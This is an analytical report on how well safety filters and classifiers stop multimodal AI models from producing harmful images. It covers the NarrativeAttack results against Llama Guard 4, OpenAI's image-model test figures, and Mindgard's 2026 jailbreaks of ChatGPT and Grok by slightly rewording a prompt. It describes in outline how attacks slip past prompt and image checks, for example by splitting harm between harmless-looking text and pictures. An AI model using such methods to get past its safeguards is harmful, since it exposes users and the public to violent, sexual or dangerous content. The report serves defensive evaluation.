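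False alarms are a problem mainly because most requests are harmless. Let h be the share of answers that are harmful, r the share of those that a filter catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it blocks by mistake. The share of blocked answers that really are harmful is:

rh / (rh + f(1 − h))

If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful answers but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones, only about 8% of the answers it blocks would be harmful. At the volume OpenAI reports, even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly block about 4 million pictures a week. Each additional check can add mistakes. Six checks that each wrongly block 1% of harmless answers would together block almost 6%, if their mistakes were unrelated.

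### What did the history filter detect?

Guo and colleagues tested filters at three of these points against NarrativeAttack, in which a model draws scenes that hint at a harmful event and then answers the question that fits them. The safety classifier Llama Guard 4 checked the scene descriptions, the generated images or the full interaction history. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, and its left column refers to the worked example in the attack's final prompt.

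| Example in the prompt | Material filtered | Janus-Pro, AdvBench | Janus-Pro, HarmBench | BAGEL, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | 94.61 | 91.25 | 92.29 |
| Harmful | Scene descriptions | 88.44 | 79.50 | 86.32 |
| Harmful | Generated images | 94.41 | 91.25 | 91.52 |
| Harmful | Full history | 2.31 | 6.75 | 2.89 |
| Harmless | None | 70.00 | 80.00 | 90.19 |
| Harmless | Full history | 66.35 | 70.00 | 85.77 |

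With the original prompt, the history filter cut the success rate on Janus-Pro with AdvBench from 94.61% to 2.31%, while filtering the images made almost no difference. This might mean that the harm was spread over the conversation and that the filter detected it by connecting the scenes.

The last two rows rule this out. When Guo and colleagues replaced the harmful worked example with an innocuous one, the history filter lowered the success rate only from 70.00% to 66.35%, even though the story, the pictures and the final question were still there. So the filter had mostly detected the example's openly harmful wording, which a check on the final prompt alone could probably have caught too.

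The history still contained the original harmful question in plain words, because the attack asks the model to choose it, often from among harmless alternatives. The filter had this question in its input and still missed most of the attacks, perhaps because so much of the surrounding material was harmless. It did somewhat better on BAGEL with HarmBench, where it lowered the success rate from 88.75% to 66.25%, blocking about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

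The filter was of some use to a defender even on Janus-Pro, because removing the harmful example to get past it lowers the attack's success on AdvBench from 94.61% to 70.00% before any filtering. On BAGEL, the same change lowers success by only about two points.

Llama Guard 4 may also be a poor choice for checking images. *SingGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing classifier, reports that Llama Guard 4 scored well below 0.7 out of 1 on most of the paper's image tests. A better image filter might have caught more of the scenes, although the attack is designed to keep them mild.

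Guo and colleagues didn't test a filter on the final answer by itself. Llama Guard 4 couldn't have provided a meaningful test because it was also the judge, so running it on the answers in the same way would have blocked every success by definition. A fair test would use one classifier to filter and another, or people, to judge. It would also include ordinary conversations to measure false alarms, since a filter that blocks everything would reduce the attack success rate to zero.

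### How accurate are joint classifiers?

Llama Guard 4 is one of several classifiers that accept text and images together. Meta made it by cutting down its Llama 4 Scout model and training the result to classify safety, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). The paper also describes SafeQwen2.5-VL, which answers a question about a picture while also sorting the picture's content into 20 categories of harm. GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and its developers trained it on 123,000 examples of text, images and combinations of the two.

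*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) separates three judgements that a single "safe" or "unsafe" label would combine: whether the picture alone is safe, including any words visible in it, whether the user's whole request is safe, and whether the assistant's response is safe. When judging the response, the classifier uses the picture and the request as context. Peng and colleagues' results on edited images suggest that the request is important context.

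These classifiers mostly check images that users upload and text that a model writes in reply. To check a coordinated answer, a classifier would have to treat the generated image as part of the response. A developer could supply the image that way, but the classifier might be less accurate on generated images than on uploaded photographs, and *InGuard* cautions that detectors may need adapting before they work on generated images.

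*SingGuard* gives some idea of the error rates. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision (P), the share of flagged items that are harmful, with recall (R), the share of harmful items that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Given only an image, the best of *SingGuard*'s models averaged 0.914 over six test sets, where 1 is a perfect score, compared with 0.857 for GuardReasoner-VL, the strongest open competitor. If precision and recall were equal, 0.914 would mean that the classifier missed about 9% of the harmful images and that about 9% of its flags were wrong. A larger share of the flags would be wrong in everyday use, where harmful images are much rarer than in a test set.

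Some individual scores were far below the averages. Llama Guard 3 Vision, an older classifier that reads both text and images, scored 0.0025 on pictures of weapons and 0.19 on violence. It had evidently learned little about harm in pictures without accompanying text, so a classifier that accepts images may still be unable to judge whether they are harmful.

Hateful memes were the hardest of the six test sets, and no model scored above 0.87 on them. They are also the closest to the problem of coordinated output, because the words and the picture often seem harmless until read together. Memes are easier to check in one respect, because the text is inside the picture and a single check receives both. A classifier might do worse on a long article with a separate picture, where it would first have to work out which sentence's meaning the picture changes.

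### Does the model refuse, or the system around it?

Commercial products combine safety training with filters, and either can cause a refusal. In tests of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, Lee and colleagues counted a refusal as model-level if the model wrote that it wouldn't help, and as system-level if the product blocked the request and returned an error message or nothing.

GPT-5 refused much more often than Gemini 2.5 in every task. In tasks that involved writing text, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model itself, while most of Gemini's came from the surrounding system. In tasks that involved making or editing an image, all of both products' refusals came from the surrounding system. Lee and colleagues think additional filters on image generation may explain this.

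In those tests, protection against harmful pictures seems to have depended on filters, and the failures are cases the filters missed. They include GPT-5's failures when it had to combine two harmless pictures into a harmful one. A filter that checked each of the two separately would have found nothing harmful. Lee and colleagues conclude that filters for a single modality can't handle such cases. That is plausible, but they could observe only the complete products, so they didn't know which filters had run or what each had received.

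An outside observer can also misclassify a refusal, because the user might see only an error when a language model declines to call an image tool. In its 2025 description of image generation in GPT-4o, OpenAI treats refusals by the chat model as a separate safeguard from blocking prompts and blocking finished images. The lack of model-level refusals might therefore depend partly on how Lee and colleagues accessed the products.

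If the theory that coherence overrides safety training is right, a separate filter has an advantage because it has no plan of its own to stay consistent with. It can still be misled by the same wording as the model. Comparing the two on the same conversation could help separate the effects of misleading wording and coherence. If a filter of similar ability recognised the harm in the text so far but the model continued anyway, misleading wording alone would be a less likely explanation.

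### OpenAI's tests of image models that reason first

The thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, adds protection inside the model through safe completions, in which the model draws a safe version of a harmful request. OpenAI measured this protection separately from its filters. Testers wrote 3,112 prompts intended to produce images that break OpenAI's policies, let the system generate the images, and recorded which checks would have caught the violating ones.

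Instant mode generates images without thinking mode's additional reasoning. Thinking mode produced few violating images, so OpenAI ran the same prompts through it more than once to collect enough.

| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
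| Violating images caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violating images caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating images missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

Thinking mode produced violating images less than a third as often, but the filters missed a much larger share of those it did produce. The two differences almost cancel out:

P(violating image gets through) = P(model draws it) × P(both checks miss it, given that the model draws it)

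This comes to 0.87% of all images in instant mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. OpenAI therefore reports almost the same final safety for both modes, 99.1% and 99.2%.

The filters probably didn't get worse. Both modes received the same prompts, and thinking mode seems to have made safe pictures from many of the most obviously harmful ones. The remaining violating images came from prompts whose harm was harder for both the model and the prompt check to recognise. A developer who measured only how many violating images the filters catch would wrongly conclude that thinking mode was less safe.

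These results are further evidence that reasoning before drawing doesn't have to make a model easier to attack. They don't isolate the effect of planning, because OpenAI had also trained thinking mode to respond safely. The prompts also came from OpenAI's own testers, and an attack designed to exploit the plan might have a different effect.

The prompt and image checks mostly missed different images, which is a good reason to use both. If their mistakes had been completely unrelated, both would have missed 2.9% of the violating images in instant mode and 12.0% in thinking mode, close to the actual 3.9% and 12.5%. But an attacker who splits harm between an innocent-looking request and an innocent-looking picture is trying to make both checks fail at once, and OpenAI's figures don't show how well the checks would work against such an attack.

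In September, OpenAI tested two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and the faster Flare, with Images 2.0 as a baseline. Unsafe images got through on 1.09% of prompts for Sunburst, 1.41% for Flare and 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI found none of these differences statistically significant. The rate for Images 2.0 was about 0.9% in April, so the result depends heavily on the test, and the April and September figures aren't comparable. The September results don't separate thinking mode from instant mode.

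The totals hide large differences between kinds of harm. The table gives Sunburst's results for four of the nine categories.

| Category | Safe image generated | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

Protection against sexual content relied almost entirely on blocking, which worked well. The wrongdoing category had the highest rate of unsafe images shown, perhaps because such images are harder to recognise as unsafe without knowing how someone intends to use them. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in the older models, which were fairly robust on sexual content but weaker on illegal and dangerous content.

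The low political figure offers limited reassurance because OpenAI's grader assessed only images. It would count a believable picture of a flooded field as safe even if the accompanying text used it to spread a false story.

Images 2.5 has a safeguard closer to what is needed to catch coordinated harm. It analyses uploaded pictures together with the prompt to detect malicious edits. This could help catch requests whose parts each look harmless, but OpenAI doesn't report separate results for it. Neither system card reports how often the safeguards block harmless pictures in general, so it's unclear how much they restrict ordinary users to achieve the low failure rates.

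OpenAI has also tested whether pictures can convey dangerous instructions. It had Images 2.0 produce images such as infographics about dangerous biological and chemical substances, then asked a bioweapons expert to assess them. The expert judged a few accurate enough that they might help a novice. This assessment was not tested in a trial with novices, but it led OpenAI to apply the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability. OpenAI then tested its monitor on 772 images of this kind and reported that precision and recall were comparable to those of its text monitor, but gave no figures.

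For Images 2.5, OpenAI had the models write their working and a final answer inside an image, and graded only the answer. Neither model reached OpenAI's threshold for high biological or cyber capability, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. An infographic combines words and drawings in one file, so an image check that can read text can examine both. The same information would be harder to catch if it were split between a paragraph and an unlabelled drawing, and these tests don't cover that case.

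Images 2.6 followed in November, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists a separate system card for it. Google also tests its image models before release, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* describes evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The companies' own test results are difficult to compare because each company chooses its own prompts and decides what counts as a violation.

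### What outside researchers found in 2026

In June 2026, the British security company Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and graphically violent images. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reports that Mindgard did this by slightly altering a widely shared prompt that people had been using to make funny pictures. The altered prompt worked on the latest public version of ChatGPT, about two months after OpenAI published its safety results for Images 2.0.

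OpenAI told the BBC that it had acted to stop this. The researchers replied that small wording changes could still get past the new measures, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). The security company Malwarebytes says Mindgard sent OpenAI a report in May and had apparently received no answer when it published its findings on 22 June, although OpenAI had responded to the BBC.

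In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that Mindgard's technique also worked on another company's model, SpaceXAI's Grok. The prompt Axios reviewed contained no explicit request for sexual or violent content.

A prompt like that gives an input check little to detect. But a graphic image is recognisable whatever prompt led to it, so the checks on finished images must have failed too, at least in the cases Mindgard showed. The findings are more worrying than an ordinary failure to understand misleading wording because they show that both kinds of check can fail on the same request in a widely used product.

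Mindgard's findings don't contradict OpenAI's figure of about 1%. The examples show that such failures occurred but don't measure how often, and a fixed set of test prompts can't include a trick nobody has thought of yet. An attacker can also retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed about 18% of the time. In practice, some prompts will almost never work, and others will work repeatedly until the developer blocks them.

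The findings are also weak evidence that coherence makes models easier to attack. ChatGPT gave at least one of the pictures a matching title, but the harm was in the picture, and nothing suggests that a plan or an earlier paragraph made the model less likely to refuse. An indirect text prompt that gets past weak image checks is enough to explain the result.

Neither Mindgard's findings nor OpenAI's published tests measure whether text and images do more harm together. Luo and colleagues did test coordinated answers, but their targets, Guo and colleagues' main targets and the two commercial products Lee and colleagues tested all date from 2024 and 2025. Since then, safe completions and the combined check on prompts and uploaded pictures may have made UnifiedAttack considerably less successful. Finding out would require running the same requests on current products with all their filters on.
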